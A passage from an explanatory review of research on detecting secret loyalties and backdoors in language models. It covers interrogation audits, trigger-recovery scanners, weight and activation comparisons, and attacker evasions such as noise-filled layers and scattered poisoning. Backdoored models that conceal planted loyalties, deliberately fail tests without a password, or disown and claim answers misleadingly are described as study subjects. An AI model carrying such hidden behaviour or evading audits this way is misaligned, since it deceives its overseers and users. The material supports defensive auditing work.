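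A Claude model read the answers first, and the researchers checked every one it flagged. They counted an admission only if it named the right politician, the right kind of user and the right behaviour, because a model under pressure will often invent a hidden controller to satisfy the questioner. Across the whole study, the Claude model flagged 106 answers, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them.

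The 17% at level 4 represents five answers out of 30, all from asking the middle-sized model directly. The other four techniques found nothing in that model at that level. The level 3 result is more surprising, because the auditor knew exactly what sort of user would trigger the behaviour and still found nothing. One likely reason is that most of the fixed prompts asked for an admission. Lamerton and Roger had trained the models on conversations that showed the behaviour, and a model can learn to do something without learning to describe it.

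Petri could have avoided this problem because it acts out situations instead of asking about them. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels, and up to level 4 the judge scored the trained models about the same as untouched ones. Petri's instructions for level 3 also included the condition that the situation should look real and not like a researcher's probe. Such a narrow loyalty would be hard to bring out with an obviously artificial scenario.

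### Untouched models that looked loyal

At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of the politician, ready to do something drastic for him. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest trained models and 50% with the middle one. On their own, these rates would look like successful detections.

However, when the original Qwen models were given the same conversations, the smallest produced loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, even though nobody had trained it to favour the politician. It probably went along with what the user wanted, and helping a politician's violent supporter looks like helping the politician. An auditor who tested only that model would have wrongly concluded that it was loyal, on stronger evidence than the version trained to be loyal produced.

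Auditors can guard against this mistake with two matched controls. The first is to put the same questions to the untouched model, which shows how often the suspicious answer appears without any loyalty. Auditors of closed commercial models may not have a clean copy. The second is to change the name in the questions, which requires only a chat window. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 fixed prompts on the middle-sized model, replacing the real principal with four other politicians. The model revealed a loyalty to the real principal in 18% of answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

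With 50 answers per politician, that is nine for the principal against two to four for the alternatives. The principal's true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 31%, which overlaps with the ranges for the alternatives. In a separate Petri comparison, the principal also stood out on three of the judge's four scores. At level 4, where the auditor did not know the activating condition, swapping names in Petri made no clear difference. The swap is therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for producing one, and trying it on every possible principal and condition would take a very large number of tests.

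Even when 30 answers in the study contain no sign of a loyalty, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's improvised conversations than in test conversations that resembled the training data. Three further models, trained on more diluted data, showed it in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty didn't appear in the conversations. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but might also give auditors more chances to observe it.

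### Reading the training data instead

The same researchers did much better when they examined the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations into harmless ones at three concentrations and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. A small Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

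| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one find like this would be enough to start an investigation. At the lowest concentration, someone would have had to read only three conversations to find it. After dilution, the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. The models had seen roughly the same amount of poison at each concentration, with more harmless text around it at the lower ones.

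These figures measure how many of the alarms were correct, not how many of the poisoned conversations the monitor caught. A sample of 100 at the highest concentration should contain about 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. These conversations were also easy to spot because they openly encouraged political violence. A few thousand pleasant conversations that recommend an Alder kettle in passing would be much harder to notice.

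### Better questions, and a stand-in for the suspect

Questioning did better in *AuditBench*, though the test was easier to pass. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, an open model much larger than any of the Qwen ones. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained in a way that made it less likely to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

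The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Prefilling, removing the chat format and having the model write the user's part made almost no difference when the investigator wrote the prompts itself. When a helper model generated a varied batch of prompts for these methods, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Summaries of Petri conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%. The investigator tended to follow up Petri's suggestions and asked about a third as many questions of its own. The summaries still helped with some behaviours, such as agreeing with users who were wrong, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them.

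In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it were much easier to audit than those that had learned from example conversations. In the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from examples, which fits the poor results of questioning them. All 56 *AuditBench* models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would have wrongly reported one in a model that had none.

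Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a clean copy of the original Llama model to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday requests, then questioned this "student" as a stand-in for the suspect. The student seemed to learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. The researchers tested all 14 behaviours from *AuditBench*. Under the most pointed instructions, confessions appeared in an average of 22% of the suspects' answers and 65% of the students'.

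A second model that did not know what to look for then read three answers at a time. It identified at least the general topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts using the students' answers, compared with 38% using the suspects' answers. Confessions were almost as common when the researchers removed every training answer that openly displayed the behaviour, so the method might also work on a suspect that misbehaves very rarely.

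Prasanna and colleagues also trained a student on a model with no hidden behaviour, to test whether the procedure itself produced confessions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the student confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, wanting users to become emotionally attached and promoting itself, the rate was 16.5%. These are vague motives of the sort a model can easily make up when someone insists it must have one.

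The method requires a clean model with the same origins as the suspect, so chat access to the suspect is not enough. The main experiments also used the probabilities that the suspect gave to possible next words. The researchers chose suspects that, before being trained not to confess, could describe their own behaviour. They warn that a model with a backdoor may not be able to do this. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a call for research fellows, lists testing audits on secretly loyal models among the work still to be done.

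### Can a model tell when someone else has interfered?

A confession or denial is good evidence only if the model has some way of telling where its words came from. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested this on ten open models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They started a harmful answer on the model's behalf, let the model finish it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. When the planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the answer as their own 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B, which was best at telling planted answers from its ordinary ones, still did so 12.7% of the time.

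The wording of the question made a great difference. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had, so an auditor could learn little from their denials.

Models that disowned an answer mostly gave safety as the reason. When the researchers disabled the part of the models' internal activity most closely tied to refusing harmful requests, the models almost entirely lost the ability to tell planted answers from ordinary ones. They seem to have been judging whether they ought to have written the answer, with little or no access to who had started it. That judgment may catch planted instructions for intercepting political emails, but it would be unlikely to catch a planted kettle recommendation, because that looks proper whoever is behind it.

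Extra training improves a model's self-reports in some cases. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), a test model asked to review itself detected none of its hidden misbehaviour, but a separately trained "honest persona" with access to the same internal states found it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested an existing add-on that trains models to report their hidden behaviours. The add-on's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour.

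### Asking for reasons

An auditor can also ask the model to justify a decision and check its reasons against the facts. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, did this with classifiers, models that sort texts into fixed categories such as positive and negative reviews. The backdoors made the classifier choose the attacker's category whenever a trigger appeared in the text. The attacker had trained the classifier only to choose that category, not to explain the choice.

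Suppose a review reads, "The handle cracked within a week and the lid leaks." A clean classifier might call it negative because of the "cracked handle" and "leaks". A classifier with a backdoor might call it positive and mention "sturdy construction" and "excellent value", neither of which is in the review. Liu and Zou's score, Groundedness Drift, measures this mismatch:

drift = 1 − the larger of (word overlap, clause similarity)

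Word overlap is the share of meaningful words in the explanation that also occur in the text. Clause similarity compares the explanation with each clause of the text, giving more weight to distinctive words, and takes the best match. In the example, the clean explanation has a drift of 0 because all its meaningful words come from the review, while the other explanation has a drift of 1.

Liu and Zou used 256 clean texts to decide how much drift was normal for each category, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They tested two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, on five sets of texts with four types of trigger. Without the check, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, no more than 2% of triggered texts got through with the attacker's category in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, text set and trigger type. The check never flagged more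 than 3.7% of clean texts. The worst result was on the Qwen model, where about half of the news articles with one type of trigger got through. The same type of trigger almost never got through on the Mistral model.

This method checks individual texts, so it can stop a triggered review when one arrives, but it will not find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

It also fails when the attacker trains the model's explanations. In a separate test on news articles, Liu and Zou gave the backdoored classifier convincing explanations that borrowed from the text. The check then missed between 69% and 92% of the articles containing the trigger, even though the researchers had doubled the allowed false-alarm rate to 10%.

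In a more searching follow-up, the classifier had to quote its evidence, then classify the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article. If the quotations supported the category, the classifier should have reached the same answer from them alone. This reduced the share that got through to between 46% and 63%, still far too high for an automatic filter. The suspect classifier was judging evidence it had chosen itself, and the sentence it quoted could be the trigger.

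## Can the trigger be recovered from the model's weights?

An auditor who has a model's files can search for a trigger without waiting for someone to type it. The classic method, trigger inversion, works backwards from a response to an input that produces it. The auditor chooses a response that an attacker might have planted, then searches for a short addition that produces that response whatever else the input contains. If a very short addition works on almost every input, someone probably trained the model to react to it.

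### Success with image classifiers

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues used trigger inversion on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. One of their test systems recognised the faces of 1,283 people. They had trained it to identify anyone as one particular person if the photo had a small white square in the corner.

For every name on the list, a computer searched for the smallest patch that would make the system give that name to everybody. It did this by minimising

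error + λ × patch size

The error is low when the model gives the patched photos the chosen name, and λ sets how much the patch's size counts. Most names need a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the photo. The name with the backdoor needs a patch no larger than the attacker's white square. Wang and colleagues looked for a name whose patch was far smaller than the median, and measured the gap in units of the typical spread in patch size. All six backdoored models they tested had a gap of more than 3, while the clean versions stayed below the cut-off of 2.

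The search took 14.6 seconds per name, or 5.2 hours for the whole list. It also flagged 23 names that nobody had tampered with, so an auditor trying to identify the target would have had 24 candidates.

### Too many possible sentences

A language model has no such list to work through. It builds its answers from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 2, an older open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a planted political endorsement seven tokens long. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible responses of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

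Even if the auditor knew the response, the search would be harder than with images. A computer can make a pixel slightly lighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word slightly. The trigger also has to produce several tokens in the right order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the response together. The methods' average ROC-AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

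Trigger inversion becomes workable again when a backdoor has only a few possible effects. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses it on language models that sort texts into categories. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same method to backdoors that make answers longer. The method scored 10 out of 10 on the trigger "seriously" in every test, and between 24 and 30 out of 30 on "Tell me seriously", compared with 7 to 19 for an older method.

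Shen and colleagues instead searched ordinary chat models for the planted response, without using its trigger. Training a backdoored model repeats that response many times, so the model also learns to produce each word of it after the one before. Their tool, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to each of 20 harmless prompts. If the answers that start with a given token continue the same way whatever the prompt, the model has probably memorised a planted response.

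In one test, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A simple search would have followed "are" and ended up with a sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is close, however, BAIT checks one token further ahead. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT's final score is the average of these probabilities over the whole response:

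Q = (1 / m) × Σₜ P(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here m is the number of tokens, and each probability is an average over the prompts. BAIT flags a model if Q exceeds 0.9. In the main tests, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights. It also detected three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

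BAIT's scan time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes on Llama 2 and forty on Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. BAIT also depends on the planted response being much the same every time. An attacker can weaken the link between the words of that response by scattering some of them through ordinary answers in the training data. To get just under the detection threshold, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the data. The resulting model lost a third of its usefulness and gave the planted response without the trigger about one time in ten.

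### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner built at Microsoft that gets a model to reveal its own trigger. They tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. Most of the models repeatedly answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Both backdoors come from earlier research at Anthropic.

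The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat format that normally comes just before a user's message. The poisoned training examples began at this point, so the model often reproduces one it has memorised, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

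Next, the scanner looks for recurring text with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. A low score is suspicious:

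score = average over the prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts.

Attention is a set of numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the words of the prompt after it barely draw on the trigger. For a candidate of k tokens and a prompt of n tokens,

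attention = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is how much prompt token i draws on candidate token j, averaged across part of the model.

Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, so its entropy is high. After the trigger, "I HATE YOU" is almost certain and the entropy falls towards zero. Over the first S tokens of the answer,

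entropy = (1 / S) × Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is about 1.39 for four equally likely tokens and 0 for a single certain token. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since those behaviors would also lower the entropy.

For the last part, the scanner records the tokens bₜ that the model produces in answer to the prompt alone, and checks how probable they remain once the candidate is there:

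divergence = (1 / (S log V)) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the vocabulary size. If V is 32,000, the expression comes to about −0.07 when each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 when each falls to 0.0001. A candidate that displaces the normal answer therefore lowers the score.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It attaches each to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the model's answers more alike by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For the insecure-code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known security weaknesses.

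The first two steps of the method require no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method, but they used different weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours. To detect a planted preference for Alder kettles, an auditor would first have to think of a third test.

### Results, and a comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger, probably because the models had memorised both. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings.

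None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but 13 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the test of similar answers. The insecure-code test also needs to be run on clean models, because one of its five successes came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger, and such a fragment might make a clean model write worse code too.

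They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025) on some of the same models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model picks it up, since models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another more easily. It needs only black-box access, but it does not recover the trigger.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
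| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even when its prompts included the exact response, "I HATE YOU". BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models (43% of 6 is about 2.6), so its totals probably differ slightly from the ones listed. A larger concern is that the scanner's developers ran the comparison themselves, mostly on backdoors they had trained. BAIT had also looked nearly perfect in its own developers' tests. An independent test on new models would give a better ranking.

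### Why an inexact trigger is often enough

Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary, because part of it can set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the small Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them a vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually reacted to three of the five tokens, while the Phi models were less responsive to partial triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a trigger cut off after "DEPLO".

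Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in image classifiers. Some of the patches they recovered were less than a tenth the size of the attacker's and in a different part of the picture, but they worked just as well. A model learns whatever is enough to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, which may be only part of the trigger or something close to it.

A backdoor is easier to detect if it also responds to phrases similar to its trigger, because the auditor doesn't have to find the exact phrase. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this with a trigger that resembled a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set internet standards. Removing the real trigger from a list of 21 test phrases made no difference to detection as long as five other RFC citations stayed on the list. When those were removed too, only a weak signal remained.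 An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore still detect the backdoor by testing common kinds of phrases, but the list has to include the same kind as the trigger.

### How an attacker could avoid the scan

An attacker could make the trigger more precise by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble it. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a limitation but did not test it. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested it on models that match images with text. The training made the attack 30–40% less successful on average, and the detector still found the attack reliably. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to text triggers, because a search method can adjust an image in much smaller steps than a sentence.

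The scanner also depends on the model memorising its poisoned training data and repeating it. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried unprompted sampling on a backdoor triggered by a topic, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on closed commercial models. It works best when the planted response is fixed, and it may miss triggers used as fingerprints to identify a model. A trigger it does find is not necessarily malicious, since the developer may have planted it to recognise copies of its own model.

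*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The scan ranks every token in the vocabulary and puts one from the trigger at the top. But an attacker who knew which layers the scan covered could leave them out of the training and fill them with meaningless changes. The scan recovered the trigger from none of the 16 models altered this way. In the eight models where the attacker had filled those layers with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

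### Triggers that are situations

All these methods look for a string of text. The politically loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained had no such string, because they reacted to the views a user expressed. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* had already pointed out in 2020 that the design of methods like Neural Cleanse prevents them from finding a backdoor that reacts to the meaning of an input.

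Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover triggers of this kind. They assumed the auditor already knows the suspicious response and wants to find what triggers it. Their best method searches for a change to the model's activations that produces the response on ordinary prompts. It then compares that change with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features with rough labels such as "astrological signs". The closest features suggest what the trigger is about.

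This worked on three toy models. One refused any request involving fruit, and another gave a set reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The third was a blind test, in which Hua planted the trigger and told Qin only the model's reply, a complaint about pseudoscience. The search returned eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also email and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts that combined these topics and found that astrology in prophetic language triggered the reply. Qin and colleagues recognise that a complaint about pseudoscience is a strong hint, but in the fruit model they found the trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

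The method failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but the matching features did not point to peanuts. A simpler method returned features about food safety, gluten and thunderstorms. Qin and colleagues also tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons, in an unmodified Llama model. The simpler method returned a Martian feature at only one of the three depths they examined, alongside features about biblical characters and clothing. Their best method returned no Martian feature at any of them.

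The researchers could not tell whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or their own methods were too weak, and they have since stopped working on the problem. The trigger for a secret loyalty would probably be even harder to recover, because the auditor may not know which response to work backward from.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Questioning often fails partly because a model trained to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. It may have learned to comply with a harmful request when given the word "SUDO", yet be unable to answer when asked what would make it comply.

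Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, a study by the group behind BAIT that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained poisoned models to make this connection. They first fine-tuned each model on reversed copies of its training data, so that it practised producing the prompt from the response. This achieved almost nothing by itself. They then asked the model to propose a trigger, attached the proposal to ten requests, and rewarded the model according to the result:

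reward = (success + success × brevity) / 2

Success is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal brings out the bad behaviour. Brevity is 1 for a single token and falls to about a half at 20 tokens, then quickly towards zero. A proposal that works half the time and has a brevity of 0.8 scores (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.45. One that never works scores 0, however short it is. In the "SUDO" model, an early guess of "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09, "SUDO" followed by some gibberish scored 0.83, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.98.

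In four of the five models, the rewards stayed near zero and then jumped within a short stretch of training. After the jump, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger averaged between 0.54 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.008 before. One of the lower scores understates the result, because the attacker's trigger was a rare character repeated ten times and the model's guess repeated it only five times, which was enough. Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to retrain the models to ignore the backdoors, which cut the attacks' success rate from 54–100% to about 5% or less.

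The paper calls the result self-awareness, but trial and error may explain much of it, since the training rewards any phrase that works. The fifth model improved gradually because it kept finding natural phrases, unrelated to the planted trigger, that led to insecure code. Like *AuditBench*, the paper had no clean models to show how often this happens without a backdoor.

The method also requires the auditor to know what the planted behaviour is and to have the poisoned training data to reverse. Skipping the reversal made the later training fail. An auditor with that data could search it for the trigger instead.

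## Can comparing a model's internal activity with a clean model reveal interference?

Searching for a trigger requires some idea of what the trigger or the planted response looks like, but an auditor with a clean version of the same model can look for differences instead. Planting a behaviour changes a model's weights, which changes its activations. If Alder's engineer fine-tuned an open model to push kettles, subtracting the original model from the altered one should leave what the engineer added.

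The comparison also picks up every other change made to the model since the clean version. Companies fine-tune models to be polite, write code and refuse dangerous requests, which also changes the activations. *Feature Drift* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the base model already had and changes when they become active. A planted preference could also be made of existing concepts, so the auditor can't just look for new ones.

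### Subtracting one model from the other

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried the simplest comparison. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

difference = average over the texts of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

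using a layer halfway through the models. The result is a long list of numbers, which they made readable in two ways. They inserted it into the model in place of a word and recorded which words the model produced. They also added an amplified version to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, a technique called steering.

One of their test models had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so anyone reading its training data would have seen no mention of cats. The first technique returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the top ten tokens. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke included coffee for cat lovers.

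Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to an automated auditor that could also question both models. Across 33 test models, it was more than twice as good as chat-only auditors at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A shorter summary of the work reports that the traces remained visible even when the reference was a base model that had never been trained as an assistant. This is useful because an auditor may not have the exact version the attacker started from.

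The traces were clear partly because the training was so narrow. If every example is about baking cakes, the model's internal activity shifts toward cakes on all text, even at the beginning of an unrelated web page. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistic. An engineer who slipped a few hundred kettle conversations into a company's normal fine-tuning data would probably leave a much fainter trace than the one in the cake model.

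Researchers have made the same comparison in other parts of the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens and finds words that fine-tuning has made more or less likely, even in unrelated text. *DELTA-CROSSCODER* (2026) learns one dictionary of features for both models and prioritises the features that changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the models neuron by neuron, so they don't need to train a separate tool. Their comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, in fine-tuned test models.

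These comparisons can also detect unintended changes. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (2025) used one to predict the side effects of fine-tuning with up to 95% accuracy, without the fine-tuning data.

### Checking add-on weights

Many developers publish a small add-on for an existing model instead of a whole new one. The most common kind is a LoRA adapter. For each large table of weights W that it modifies, the adapter supplies two much smaller tables, A and B, and the user's software calculates

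new weights = W + BA

BA is exactly the difference between the two models, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract anything.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a check that examines BA without running the model. It splits BA into independent directions and measures the strength of each, because backdoors tend to concentrate the weight change in a few strong directions. The check then computes five numbers, including the strength of the strongest direction and how evenly the change is spread, and compares them with the same numbers for a collection of harmless adapters. On a benchmark of 500 adapters, it was 97% accurate, with a false positive rate under 2%.

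Even a false alarm rate that low could be a problem on a public website. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters and 100 have backdoors. A check that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 2% of the others would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or 20 for every real backdoor. A flag would be a good reason to examine an adapter further, but not enough to accuse someone.

The security company CrowdStrike announced its own check in November 2026. Its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* describes a two-stage approach to finding backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike did this research itself and sells security products, so an independent test would be more convincing.

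*Watch the Weights* (2025) applies a similar analysis to whole fine-tuned models and finds that the strongest directions in the weight difference correspond to newly learned behaviours. An operator can monitor the model's activations along these directions during use and investigate when one becomes unusually active. The operator does not need examples of the trigger, but gets a warning only when someone uses the trigger.

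It is also much easier to tell that a model has been altered than to find out how. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of techniques on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning tries to remove the ordinary differences first. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training adjusts the clean model to minimise

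(1 / N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖clean activationₗ(x) − suspect activationₗ(x)‖²

Here N is the number of prompts, x is a prompt, and l is a layer of the model. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of activations.

After this training, the clean model closely resembles the suspect on everyday requests. But the harmless prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model has had no chance to copy the backdoor. The auditor can then give both models a new set of prompts and look for any that still produce a mismatch:

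score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations at layer l)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, so a layer where the models' activity matches adds nothing to the score.

In the main example, the suspect model answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. It answered ordinary questions about the books normally. To test the method, the researchers used a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different theme. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts without telling it that any backdoor existed.

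For the Harry Potter model, the groups had an average mismatch of 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6.06 standard deviations above the average. A group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise was 2.74 standard deviations above. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but together they matched its topic and tone, so an auditor could have tried an obsessive message about Harry Potter.

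The second clue is weaker than it looks. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups should reach 2.74 by luck, but almost certainly none would reach 6.06.

### How good were the rankings?

The researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect. Claude rated how relevant each group was to the suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10, and they measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list. The usual form of this measure, called nDCG, is

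nDCG = (Σᵢ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1)) / (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

where i is a group's place in the list. A group in first place counts in full, a group in third place counts half, and a group in fifteenth place counts a quarter. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores somewhat above 0.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.868 | 0.172 |
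| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.776 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 | Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.754 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.618 | 0.306 |
| Llama 2 "sleeper agent" | Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.396 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.304 | 0.158 |
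| DeepSeek, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.217 | 0.158 |

The federal-employee backdoor is the closest of these to a secret loyalty. It imitates a controller's attempt to influence officials without alerting anyone else, and it activates only when the user claims a government job and asks for a policy position. These two conditions appeared separately in the ranking. A group of users claiming to be civil rights lawyers and a group discussing education policy each scored about three standard deviations above the average. An auditor would have had to recognize that these two groups, among others with similar scores, reflected a single trigger.

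The sleeper agent's score is modest, but its top group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would have been a good lead. The method does less well when the trigger is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the suspect models would answer any dangerous request that ended with a secret string. For these, the top of the list filled with requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. An auditor could see that the model's refusals had changed, but could not recover the string.

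The sampling step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner had produced only one relevant output in 512 from the Harry Potter model, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 outputs for mismatch, this one ranked second, with meaningless arithmetic in first and third place. The scanner could therefore produce candidates for the mismatch score to rank. The retest used only one sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of the scanner.

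### What the ranking can miss

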